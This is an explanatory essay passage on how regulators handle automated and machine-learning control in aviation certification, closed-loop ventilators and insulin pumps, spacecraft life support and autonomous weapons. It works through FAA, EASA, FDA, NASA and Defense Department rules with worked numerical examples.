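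At levels A to C, engineers trace each line of code to a requirement, and each requirement to code and tests. A line without a requirement might do something nobody asked for, so engineers have to explain or remove it.

### Why learned software fits badly

The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that designers normally divide each requirement into smaller ones until they have described the whole program. They can't do this for a trained neural network. If the network finds runways in camera images, they can still write the first requirement, for example that it must locate the runway's edges to within a stated error. But training then produces thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can match an individual weight to a requirement.

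Code coverage tests also lose most of their value. The code that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so processing a single photograph might run almost every line. The engineers would then have nearly complete coverage at level C but know very little about how the network would handle the next one. Any mistakes are likely to be in the weights, which this kind of coverage does not measure.

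A neural network with fixed weights normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, and the FAA describes such software as deterministic. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that the traditional method assumes deterministic software, but its claim that neural networks do not satisfy this assumption is not quite right. The real difficulty is that engineers cannot predict from the weights what the network will do with an image they have not tried.

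Some software produced by an automated process is relatively easy to examine. The FAA cites ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system whose designers replaced hand-written scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning. ACAS X chooses its advice from fixed tables, so an engineer can look up what it would recommend in a given encounter, although the tables are very large.

The FAA suggests that engineers use conventional methods for the code and hardware that run a neural network, and new methods for the trained model, which they would treat as a mathematical function. EASA's new method, learning assurance, focuses much of the checking on the training data and on evidence that the model works across its operational design domain, the full range of conditions its designers intend it for.

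According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that this range contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into boxes to see whether each has enough data. With d conditions, each divided into k intervals, the number of boxes is

k^d

Dividing distance, height and sideways position into ten intervals each gives 1,000 boxes. Doing the same for the aircraft's roll, pitch and heading, the sun's angle, visibility, runway width and wetness brings the total to 10 billion. Testing one image from each box, at one image a second, would take about 317 years and would show only that the detector had worked once in each box. Engineers can leave out impossible combinations and merge similar ones, but they have to justify those choices.

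### Assistance, teaming and advanced automation

EASA also classifies AI into four levels by how much authority it has, according to its paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The sublevels in the table follow *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay about the latest draft of EASA's concept paper on AI.

| Level | Role of the software | Role of the person |
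|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background | No direct contact with the software |
| 1A | Improves what the person can perceive | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help the person reach a goal | Oversees it and can override it |
| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal | Oversees it and can override it |
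| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Can step in when alerted |
| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | None |

Level 1 is assistance, Level 2 is human-AI teaming, and Level 3 is advanced automation. In the terms used earlier, Level 2 has a human on the loop. These levels do not measure danger, so EASA also considers the design assurance level. A Level 3 system that dims the cabin lights could do less harm than a Level 1 system that shows a pilot the aircraft's altitude.

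The FAA wants engineers to handle the relationship between pilots and AI as an ordinary matter of automation and human factors, unless AI introduces a new risk. It also objects to describing AI as a crew member. In its view, software may perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot", because a pilot who expects human behaviour from a machine may misunderstand how it fails. EASA's term "human-AI teaming" encourages that misunderstanding, although EASA's levels are useful for working out who can stop an action.

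### What EASA's proposal would allow

EASA published the proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and gave the public three months to comment. It responds to the EU AI Act, which leaves most aviation equipment to aviation law but requires new aviation rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día, a trade publication, reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes both supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data).

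In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, EASA says that the proposal sets boundaries by "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and by preventing continuous learning in safety-related ones. The limit on criticality comes from the second issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, whose guidance EASA described as neither definitive nor detailed. EASA expected to restrict applications with learned components at level A or B, because it had so little experience of them, and to revisit the restriction later. This restriction would leave levels C, D and E open. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the new rules, bases the work on the second issue.

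A company may train its software on new data collected in service, but it must do so away from the aircraft and introduce the result through a controlled change. If the runway detectors on an airline's 200 aircraft kept learning in flight, after a month the airline might have 200 different detectors, none of them the version that the engineers tested. A detector on an aircraft that had landed mostly at desert airports might have become worse at recognising runways in snow.

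The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. It expects to assess each new version of a learned system before anyone uses it. For learning systems, it suggests that regulators might need new rules, such as repeated certification. In 2024, it expected learning systems to remain a research topic for more than three years.

NPA 2025-07 would have limited effect by itself because its requirements are general. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would connect them to the rules for particular areas of aviation. The terms of reference list 17 sets of rules that EASA intends to amend, on subjects from airworthiness to drones and air traffic control. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference lists NPA 2025-07 among the agency's recent work, but not the second proposal.

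The same list includes the proposed third issue of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026, on which EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August. The proposed issue adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (drawing conclusions from stored knowledge). It discusses operations in which the human user is remote or absent, but it is also guidance, so it does not authorise anyone to fly an aircraft that way.

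### One runway detector, two functions

Daedalean, a Swiss company, has worked on a camera system that looks for the runway and guides the pilot towards it. AIN (2024), an aviation news service, describes it as Level 1A. The pilot still decides whether to follow the guidance.

The detector's assurance level depends on how the pilot uses it. On a clear day, a pilot who can see the runway and has a conventional landing aid would probably notice if the detector pointed to a parallel taxiway. The error would add to the pilot's work or reduce safety margins, which suggests level D or C, within the limit that EASA expected. In thick fog with no other guidance, the same error might lead the pilot to fly into the ground. The detector would still be Level 1A, but it would fall outside the limit because its failure could be catastrophic.

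Now suppose that the detector sends its output to the autopilot, which steers the aircraft to touchdown while the pilot watches. This is Level 2, probably 2A, because the system acts and the pilot can override it. The proposal covers Level 2, so the detector's authority would not exclude it. The difficulty is how little time the pilot has. An airliner descending at 700 feet a minute covers its last 60 feet in about five seconds. If it is flying at 140 knots and the detector makes it drift 3 degrees off course, it moves sideways by

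72 m/s × sin 3° × 5 s ≈ 19 metres

The edge of a typical runway is about 22 metres from the centre line, so the outer wheels might already be off the paved surface. An engineer would probably assign this function to level A, which is well outside the limit.

Conventional equipment has landed airliners automatically in fog for decades. It follows radio beams from the runway and is duplicated so that faults can be detected. Steering a landing is therefore not restricted to human pilots.

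A designer could also try to make the detector less critical, for example by adding a conventional run-time monitor that makes the aircraft climb away if the camera disagrees with satellite navigation. If the monitor caught every dangerous error in time, a detector failure would cause only an abandoned landing. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) expects military aircraft to need this kind of solution. It says it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve the problems of verifying AI without "architectural mitigation", meaning protection provided by the design of the surrounding system.

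The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for systems whose failure could lead to a loss of control, since a small drone's crash would usually endanger fewer people than a larger aircraft's. A company could therefore gain experience by letting the detector land drones before proposing the same function for a passenger aircraft.

### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's roadmap is a plan and sets no rules. Like the NRC, the agency considers its existing regulations broadly adequate for AI, but there is no accepted way to show that software built with machine learning meets them. The FAA encourages companies to start with low-criticality functions, perhaps those whose failure would have minor effects, and agrees with each company on suitable evidence in documents called issue papers.

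The FAA planned to draw on several such projects in early 2026 to set out general positions on particular uses. It gave no date for the more widely applicable advisory circulars. It thought methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029 if research and cooperation went well. Much depends on an industry standard that the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing together. The roadmap gave no date for the standard, but *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* reports a target of December 2026 for the European version, ED-324.

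In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that the roadmap cites. The revocation makes little difference to aircraft because the FAA's airworthiness regulations do not depend on the order.

### Flying with fewer than two pilots

Large airliners normally have at least two pilots in the cockpit. Manufacturers have proposed letting one of them rest elsewhere during the cruise, which EASA calls extended minimum-crew operations. A later step would be a single pilot for the whole flight. EASA commissioned a study of both ideas that combined a hazard review with flight simulator trials, and published its conclusions in 2025.

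The researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in a present-day cockpit would be as safe as two. Their concerns included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, making a mistake that nobody else notices, or leaving the controls to use the toilet. A colleague woken in an emergency may also need time to become fully alert.

A second pilot in the cockpit can take over if the first becomes incapacitated. Suppose this happens to a pilot once in a million hours. If airlines flew 10 million hours a year with one pilot in the cockpit, they could expect ten cases a year in which nobody was in control until the other pilot returned. With two pilots in the cockpit whose illnesses are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in a trillion. Shared causes such as fumes or food poisoning make the real chance higher, but it is still much lower than the chance of losing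 a single pilot.

The finding applies to current cockpits. Equipment that detected a sleeping pilot, checked the pilot's actions and flew safely until help arrived might change the result. That equipment would have to be very reliable, because it would replace a person who is there on every flight.

### Software that lands the aircraft in an emergency

Many small aircraft have no second pilot to take over. The electronics company Garmin developed Autoland for these aircraft, and the FAA first certified it in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can start itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on factors such as fuel, weather and runway length, announces its plan by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. It runs on conventional software and finds the runway using satellite navigation and a database, not by recognising it in a camera image.

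Autoland made its first landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland started automatically. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots were able to fly but chose to leave Autoland in control, and it landed the aircraft safely at an airport near Denver.

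This landing shows that the system can work outside tests, but one success is little evidence of how often it would fail. The landing also did not test what happens when nobody on board can fly, because the pilots could have taken over.

Regulators can accept such wide authority for Autoland because it is meant to take over only when the pilot cannot fly. If the only pilot is unconscious, the aircraft will almost certainly crash, so a system that landed safely nine times out of ten would save most of those on board. The stricter requirement is that it must not take control when the pilot is flying normally. Activation conditions and a simple way for the pilot to cancel it help prevent this. The case for Autoland would be much weaker if airlines wanted to use it to replace a healthy second pilot.

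### The cost of waiting

The objection that a strict limit can keep out a safer machine also applies to aircraft. Manufacturers have to wait longest for approval of functions whose failure could kill people, and these are often the same functions that could protect them. The FAA, which met companies throughout 2023 and 2024 before it wrote its roadmap, acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to adoption.

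Suppose that pilots of a certain small aircraft have ten landing accidents in every million landings. A runway detector would prevent six of them but cause one new accident, so the total would fall to

10 − 6 + 1 = 5

A traditional assessment counts the one accident that the detector causes but not the six it prevents. On these figures, there would be five more accidents per million landings without the detector than with it.

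EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but it accepts that some AI applications demonstrably improve safety, and it now seems willing to give some credit for that. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper would allow a system with a "net safety benefit" to have an assurance level one step lower than usual, if an EASA board agreed. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and every system would have to meet a minimum level.

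If EASA kept its limit between levels B and C, this concession could allow machine learning in some level B functions. The detector that steers an airliner to the runway would still be excluded because it would remain at level A. A lower assurance level also means less checking, so the detector might cause more accidents than its makers predicted. In the example above, the benefit would disappear if it caused six accidents per million landings instead of one.

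Many pilots want tighter limits. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that people must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warned against giving AI, at its present stage of development, even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Applied strictly, this position would rule out Level 2. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or a Level 3B system before 2050. These dates are expectations, not legal limits, so a company with good enough evidence could apply sooner.

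## Which life-support functions may be automated?

Conventional automatic equipment already controls many life-support functions in hospitals and spacecraft, usually within set limits and with a person able to take over. Neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor NASA bans automatic control. In both settings, a failure of the air supply can kill someone within minutes. A slow human response can also kill, for example if nobody is at the bedside when a patient's lungs suddenly get worse. Machine-learning software has a much smaller role, and in breathing support it mostly advises the people who adjust the treatment.

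### How a closed-loop ventilator works

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe adequately. On a conventional ventilator, a clinician chooses settings such as the size and rate of the breaths, which stay fixed until someone changes them. A closed-loop ventilator monitors the patient and adjusts the settings itself. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on Hamilton Medical ventilators, is one example. The clinician sets the targets and, according to Hamilton Medical, decides how far the machine controls the treatment.

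The machine relies mainly on two measurements. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying, and another sensor measures the carbon dioxide in the air the patient breathes out. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of a trial of this mode, lists the usual targets as 92 to 96 per cent for oxygen saturation and 35 to 45 millimetres of mercury for carbon dioxide pressure.

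The machine then adjusts four settings, breath by breath, according to *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*. Two of them, the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs partly open between breaths, mainly affect the patient's oxygen. The other two, the volume and rate of the breaths, mainly affect carbon dioxide. Part of each breath only fills the airways, where the blood cannot take up oxygen or release carbon dioxide, so the useful ventilation per minute is

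(V − D) × f

where V is the volume of a breath, D is the part that stays in the airways, and f is the number of breaths per minute. With 14 breaths of 500 millilitres, of which 150 stay in the airways, the useful ventilation is 4.9 litres a minute. Once the patient is stable, the carbon dioxide level is inversely proportional to this figure. To bring the level down from 50 to 40, the machine must therefore raise useful ventilation by a quarter, to about 6.1 litres. It could give 17 or 18 breaths a minute, or make each breath larger. Large breaths can injure the lungs and small ones are mostly wasted in the airways, so the machine calculates the combination that takes the least work.

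The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) suggests limiting how much treatment such a controller can give at any moment, how much it can give over time and how fast it can change the amount. For example, a machine that supplies oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never let the mixture fall below 21 per cent oxygen, the level in ordinary air, whatever its algorithm calculates.

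Alarms need particular care because a good controller can hide a problem. Suppose a patient's lungs are failing, and over six hours the machine raises the oxygen concentration from 30 to 90 per cent to keep the blood oxygen reading at 94 per cent. An alarm set to sound when that reading falls below 90 stays silent, although the patient is much sicker and the machine can barely raise the concentration any further. With manual settings, the reading would have dropped and the alarm would have brought someone. The FDA therefore advises manufacturers to have the device show how much treatment it is giving and warn the user as it approaches its limits.

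If a sensor comes off, the controller stops receiving the readings it needs and should enter a fallback mode. The FDA gives the example of a drug pump that continues at a predetermined rate and alerts the user. The user needs to know why the device changed mode and how much of the drug the patient has already received, and the designer has to allow for the time the user takes to respond. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given by hand.

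A plausible but wrong reading is harder to deal with than a missing one. Carbon monoxide poisoning can make a pulse oximeter read too high, so a closed-loop ventilator might reduce the oxygen supplied to a patient who badly needs it. The ACTiVE trial excluded patients whose oximeter readings were unreliable for reasons like this.

### What US regulators expect of makers

The FDA's guidance covers any device that measures a patient's body and adjusts treatment in response, including ventilators, anaesthesia machines, insulin systems, and pumps that control blood pressure. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA recommends developing the controller according to the international standard IEC 60601-1-10 or an equivalent method. The standard covers matters such as fallback modes, alarms, records of what the device did, and how quickly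 and smoothly the device brings a measurement back to its target.

Life support is difficult to automate in large part because two people may respond differently to the same dose, and one person's response may change during an illness. Separate controllers can also affect each other. An anaesthetic often lowers blood pressure, so a device that deepens anaesthesia may cause a second device to give more of a drug that raises blood pressure. Both devices could work correctly when tested alone and still harm the patient when used together. The FDA asks manufacturers to study such interactions and to consider that users may trust the automation too much or lose skill.

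The FDA puts continuous ventilators in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes for devices, even though they can keep a patient alive. It confirmed this classification in a letter about a 2026 application. The class depends partly on whether known controls can make the type of device reasonably safe. Companies can usually sell a Class II device after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective. Unlike a safety integrity level, an FDA class does not set a maximum failure rate.

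This route could become a problem for learned software. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) found that 96 per cent of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices had used it, and cites earlier research that traced many such comparisons back to devices without any AI. If a company compared a neural network with a conventional ventilator controller, similar results in ordinary patients would be weak evidence of how the network might behave with an unusual patient.

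### The largest ventilator trial

According to The Bottom Line, no large randomised trial had compared closed-loop ventilation with conventional care before ACTiVE. The trial ran in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland from October 2020 to June 2025. Within an hour of the start of ventilation, investigators randomly assigned patients to closed-loop ventilation with INTELLiVENT-ASV or to conventional ventilation under a written protocol. Staff could override the automatic settings at any time, so there was a human on the loop.

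*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports no significant difference between the two methods in the trial's main measure, the number of days, out of 28, that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. The table gives this and several other results.

| Result | Closed-loop (602 patients) | Conventional (599 patients) |
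|---|---|---|
| Median days alive and off the ventilator | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, among survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe lack of oxygen in the blood | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, mostly turning the patient face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Severe oxygen shortage and rescue treatment were less common in the automatic group, which is encouraging, but the differences were no longer statistically significant after the investigators corrected for the number of comparisons. The automatic mode also did better on a score for the quality of ventilation, although only 13 per cent of patients had enough data to calculate it. Survivors in the automatic group spent slightly longer on the ventilator, but this difference might also be due to chance.

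The trial is too small to support The Bottom Line's conclusion that it "establishes safety" for this kind of ventilation. With about 600 patients in each group, the results are compatible with anything from about five fewer deaths per 100 patients to six more. The trial also provides little evidence about rare controller faults. If each of the 602 patients spent three days on the automatic mode, the total would be about 43,000 hours. Even if no dangerous faults occurred in that time, the formula used earlier would only support a claim that they occur at most once in about 14,000 hours, while even SIL 1 allows at most one in 100,000.

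The trial also compared automation with unusually good human care. The conventional group's staff were interested enough in ventilation to join a trial, and they worked in two countries with strong health services. A hospital with one nurse for many patients might benefit more from automation, but it might also respond more slowly to the machine's alarms. The investigators had to exclude about a fifth of the randomised patients because they could not obtain written consent, although the proportions were similar in both groups.

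These results do not establish whether US hospitals may use the mode. Hamilton Medical (2020) announced that the FDA had accepted the mode into its Breakthrough Device Program that year. The program is meant to give patients earlier access to promising devices, but acceptance does not permit sale.

### Insulin software that adapts to its user

The clearest example of an authorised device that learns to adjust treatment without approval of each dose is a system for type 1 diabetes. People with this disease need insulin to live, but too much can make them unconscious or kill them. In May 2023 the FDA cleared the iLet Dosing Decision Software for people aged six and over (FDA, 2023). The software reads a glucose sensor every five minutes, calculates a dose and commands a pump to deliver it. It needs only the user's weight to start, then continually adapts to their insulin needs. Users announce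 meals but do not calculate or approve doses.

The maker, Beta Bionics, calls this "lifelong adaptive learning". The software is a borderline case of a learned system. Its doses depend on data from the user, but it adapts through control algorithms designed for this one job, which is a much narrower kind of learning than training a large neural network. As in the factory program described earlier, engineers chose the form of the calculation and the numbers came from data.

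Dose limits restrict what the software can do as it learns. It can give at most 3 units of insulin in one automatic correction based on the glucose sensor. But twelve such doses in an hour would total 36 units, close to what many adults need in a day, so limiting single doses is not enough. The FDA's general guidance therefore also suggests limiting the total, including treatment that the body has not yet responded to. If the glucose sensor stops working, the iLet continues a background dose based on past needs, and the user can enter finger-prick readings for a short time.

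Beta Bionics tested the device in a 13-week randomised trial of 440 adults and children at 16 US sites. The main comparison was between 219 people who used the device with one of two common insulins and 107 who kept their usual treatment. HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months, fell from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent with the device and stayed at 7.7 per cent with usual treatment. Both groups spent about the same share of time with dangerously low blood sugar. Episodes so severe that the person needed help were more frequent with the device, at 17.7 per 100 person-years against 10.8. Because the trial was short, these rates reflect only about ten episodes against three, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

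The trial therefore shows a real improvement in blood sugar but was too small to rule out an increase in severe episodes. It also tested the whole system, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the software's ability to adapt.

The FDA's list has no obvious comparable device for breathing. Alshahrani counted 22 entries from January 2023 to June 2026 in anaesthesiology, the group that includes breathing devices. Most were home tests for sleep apnoea or programs that analyse lung sounds, neither of which adjusts treatment. The list is not exhaustive, so a learned controller could be missing from it. One recent product, Syncron-E, analyses ventilator recordings to find breaths that the patient tried to take but the machine missed. According to the trade magazine RT, it helps respiratory therapists assess the patient, and the therapists make any changes to the settings.

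### Software that changes after authorisation

A device like the iLet keeps adapting to its user after the FDA has cleared it. Its maker may also want to update the software for all users. If the maker retrains the model, it would ordinarily have to consider whether the change needs another FDA review.

The FDA issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* explains that a maker can use such a plan to describe future updates to an AI model. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those updates without a new application. A plan might, for example, allow retraining on more patients as long as the new version passes the same tests. A change outside the plan could still need a new review.

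In April 2026 the FDA cleared a version of the iLet pump with such a plan. The clearance covers the pump that delivers the insulin, not the software that chooses the dose, so it does not show that the maker may change the dosing algorithm in the same way.

The FDA has been more open to software that learns while in use than aviation regulators, who want learned software to stay fixed between controlled updates. This is partly because each iLet learns about only one person, so if it learns something wrong, the mistake affects only that person. A retrained model sent to 100,000 users could harm many of them before anyone noticed. In its guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA makes no specific recommendations on machine learning for the initial design, but it asks makers to describe the model and its training, and to show that the patients in the data resemble those who will use the device.

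### Air and water in a spacecraft

A spacecraft must supply everyone on board with breathable air and drinkable water. On the International Space Station, conventional controllers do much of the routine work. The equipment that removes carbon dioxide switches automatically between collecting the gas and releasing it. The water processor checks its output and reprocesses any water that is unsuitable. If a detector senses smoke, software can stop the fans that would feed the fire. Ground controllers monitor and command the equipment, and the crew makes repairs.

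Some of this work could wait for a person, depending on the function. Suppose four people live in a cabin of 100 cubic metres and the carbon dioxide remover fails. Together they breathe out about 2.2 cubic metres of the gas a day, so its concentration rises by about 0.1 percentage points an hour. The concentration would take more than a day to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent, a level that causes headaches and laboured breathing. The crew would have time to ask Earth for advice, even from Mars, where a signal's round trip can take about 45 minutes.

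A hole in the cabin leaves much less time. The pressure falls by half in roughly

t = 0.69 V/(200 A) seconds

where V is the cabin's volume in cubic metres and A is the area of the hole in square metres. A round hole 1 centimetre across would halve the pressure in about 74 minutes, and one 5 centimetres across would do so in about 3 minutes. In the second case, advice from Earth would arrive far too late, and a crew member who was asleep might not react in time either. Closing a valve automatically is then much safer than waiting for approval.

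### When a crew may take over

NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft are internal requirements, but they also apply to companies' spacecraft when NASA uses them for its missions. The main procedure, *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (NPR 8705.2C, 2017), is mandatory. Human rating means certifying that a spacecraft is fit to carry people. The procedure's printed expiry date was July 2022, but NASA still lists it among its human-rating rules. The technical requirements are now in a separate 2023 standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, which NASA applies to the missions the procedure covers.

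Under this NASA standard, the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control a system if the mission requires it, or if doing so would prevent a catastrophe or an abandoned mission. The crew must also be able to override "higher level software control and automation". NASA makes an exception if switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. For instance, software might be closing several valves to isolate a large leak, and an override could leave some of them open. To use the exception, a designer would have to show that the danger came from the handover, not just that the software usually performed better than the crew.

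NASA has a similar rule for steering. A spacecraft must let the crew manually control its path and orientation, except during the part of a launch within the atmosphere, if the stresses on the vehicle leave too little margin for manual control to help. NASA's default is that the crew can take control, with exceptions for particular functions and moments.

Any function whose loss would be catastrophic must also be able to operate "autonomously", by which NASA means independently of Earth. An astronaut who turns a valve by hand without help from mission control would satisfy this requirement. The nuclear regulators' definition of autonomy, given earlier, is much more demanding.

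### Life support far from Earth

Long signal delays strengthen the case for more capable onboard software. Mission control cannot help with a fast emergency on Mars, and a small crew cannot watch every pump for two or three years. *Space AI* (2025) argues that the most credible role for AI in life support is still "decision support embedded within conservative control architectures". The AI would forecast how much oxygen and water the crew will need, detect unusual trends and recommend actions, while conventional equipment keeps the air and water within certified limits.

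A more ambitious design would let software act on its own conclusions. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) proposes adding an outer "autonomy loop" around each ordinary control loop. The inner loop might keep the oxygen in a room at its target, while the outer loop changed the target if the crew moved elsewhere or the supply ran low. The outer loop is meant to handle surprises, the ability engineers find hardest to test. If the inner loop rejected any target outside the range people can breathe safely, the outer loop's mistakes would waste oxygen but should not suffocate anyone.

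Engineers cannot run a randomised trial on hundreds of Mars crews, so they depend heavily on simulation. *HabSim* (Vaccino, 2025) describes a simulator for deep-space habitats, part of a NASA-funded research programme. It models how damage spreads from one system to another and how people or machines detect and repair it. In the demonstration, a fire spreads through a lunar habitat, and repeated runs with random variations help researchers judge how well a design would cope. Such simulations could expose a controller's weaknesses cheaply, but the simulator is not evidence that any AI system can safely run a habitat.

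### Would a strict ban make patients and crews safer?

A ban on all automatic control of life support would do more harm than good. At 17 breaths a minute, a ventilator that adjusts every breath makes more than 24,000 adjustments a day, and nobody could approve each one. The ventilator trial found no clear benefit in survival or time on the ventilator, so it gives hospitals little reason to require closed-loop control and no clear reason to forbid it. In the insulin trial, the automatic system controlled blood sugar better than usual treatment, which is evidence against a general ban.

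A ban limited to learned controllers is easier to defend. As with a reactor trip, a learned controller would have to improve on conventional equipment, not just on a busy nurse. Fixed limits also protect ventilator patients less than they might seem to. In the ACTiVE trial, the carbon dioxide target was about 35 for patients with brain injuries and 45 to 55 for those with long-term high carbon dioxide. A single range covering both groups would let the software give either group the wrong treatment. Someone has to enter the right limits for each patient, and the software must not be able to change them.

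But a permanent ban would also rule out software that detected a failing lung hours earlier than existing controllers. A better rule would let learned software first recommend settings, and then make small adjustments within limits a clinician had set for that patient, with a conventional controller ready to take over. Clinical trials can test whether this improves oxygen levels or reduces alarms, but its effect on survival will be hard to measure. If about 37 per cent of patients die, as in ACTiVE, a trial would need some 37,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. Regulators will therefore have to rely largely on the limits, the backup controller and close monitoring after approval.

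## How far may machines control weapons?

Armed forces already let machines fire without human approval for each shot, mainly to shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or a base. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the most detailed US rule on them is an internal directive that bans none. The US military requires senior officials to approve most weapons that select their own targets, but it exempts supervised missile defences from that review. Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons.

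### Where the US directive draws the line

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

A missile that homes in on a tank an officer has picked out on a screen is semi-autonomous, and it still is if the officer picks a particular column of six tanks. A drone sent to patrol a valley and attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is a class of targets rather than a specific group. The same recognition software could guide all three attacks.

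Under the directive, a weapon does not need AI to count as autonomous. A gun that fires at anything approaching faster than a set speed qualifies, although the nuclear regulators would call it automation. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees a critical gap here because there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets probably falls under the last exclusion. Even if an officer approved every recommendation without checking it, the weapon that fired would still count as semi-autonomous.

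### Human judgement and the senior review

The design of all these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The directive neither defines "appropriate" nor requires a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguous wording from the 2012 version and for allowing exports, which would end exclusive US control over the weapons.

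There is some reason for the flexibility, because a commander can exercise judgement before an attack as well as during it. If the drone in the valley mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, the expected number of wrong attacks is

number of civilian vehicles it examines × 1/1,000

If a weapon mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target, the expected number it attacks is 0.002 in a valley with two civilian vehicles and two on a road with 2,000. The commander's choice of place and time can therefore change the risk a thousandfold, even though the software is the same. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator for more input. But a commander can judge the risk in advance only if the weapon's error rate is known and the area stays as expected.

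Most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review twice, once before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that testing is realistic and includes possible enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

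Approval covers a particular use, so a weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A drone approved for destroying radar stations in a desert would probably need another review before it could attack vehicles in a city.

Unlike the civilian standards described earlier, the directive sets no maximum failure rate. The department must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting its military objectives, and the reviewers decide what is acceptable. The deputy secretary may waive the review for urgent military need. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, describes the 2023 version as the first major update since then.

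### Why missile defence is exempt

An autonomous weapon does not need the senior review if it defends a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks". An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, and it may select only equipment as targets. Similar exemptions cover the defence of uncrewed vehicles and the use of non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. These weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review.

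The wording suggests that speed is the main reason. A ship's radar cannot see a missile that is flying just above the waves until the missile comes over the horizon. For a radar and a missile at heights of h₁ and h₂ metres, the distance in kilometres is roughly

d ≈ 4.1 (√h₁ + √h₂)

A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 800 metres a second, the missile covers that distance in 35 seconds. If the ship has to hit it at least 2 kilometres away, and the interceptor needs a few seconds to get there, the crew has about 30 seconds to fire. An operator who takes 10 seconds to check each target could approve at most three launches. If eight missiles arrived together, at least five would get through, even if the operator judged every target correctly.

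Speed alone would not justify exempting missile defences, since an attack on a fast-moving car may also leave little time to decide. But a missile defence has the narrower job of protecting a nearby ship or base against objects that look and move differently from most others, and failing to fire could kill everyone on board. The operator can also turn off the automatic mode when friendly aircraft are nearby. However, restricting targets to equipment protects people less than it seems to, because equipment includes aircraft with people inside.

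### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

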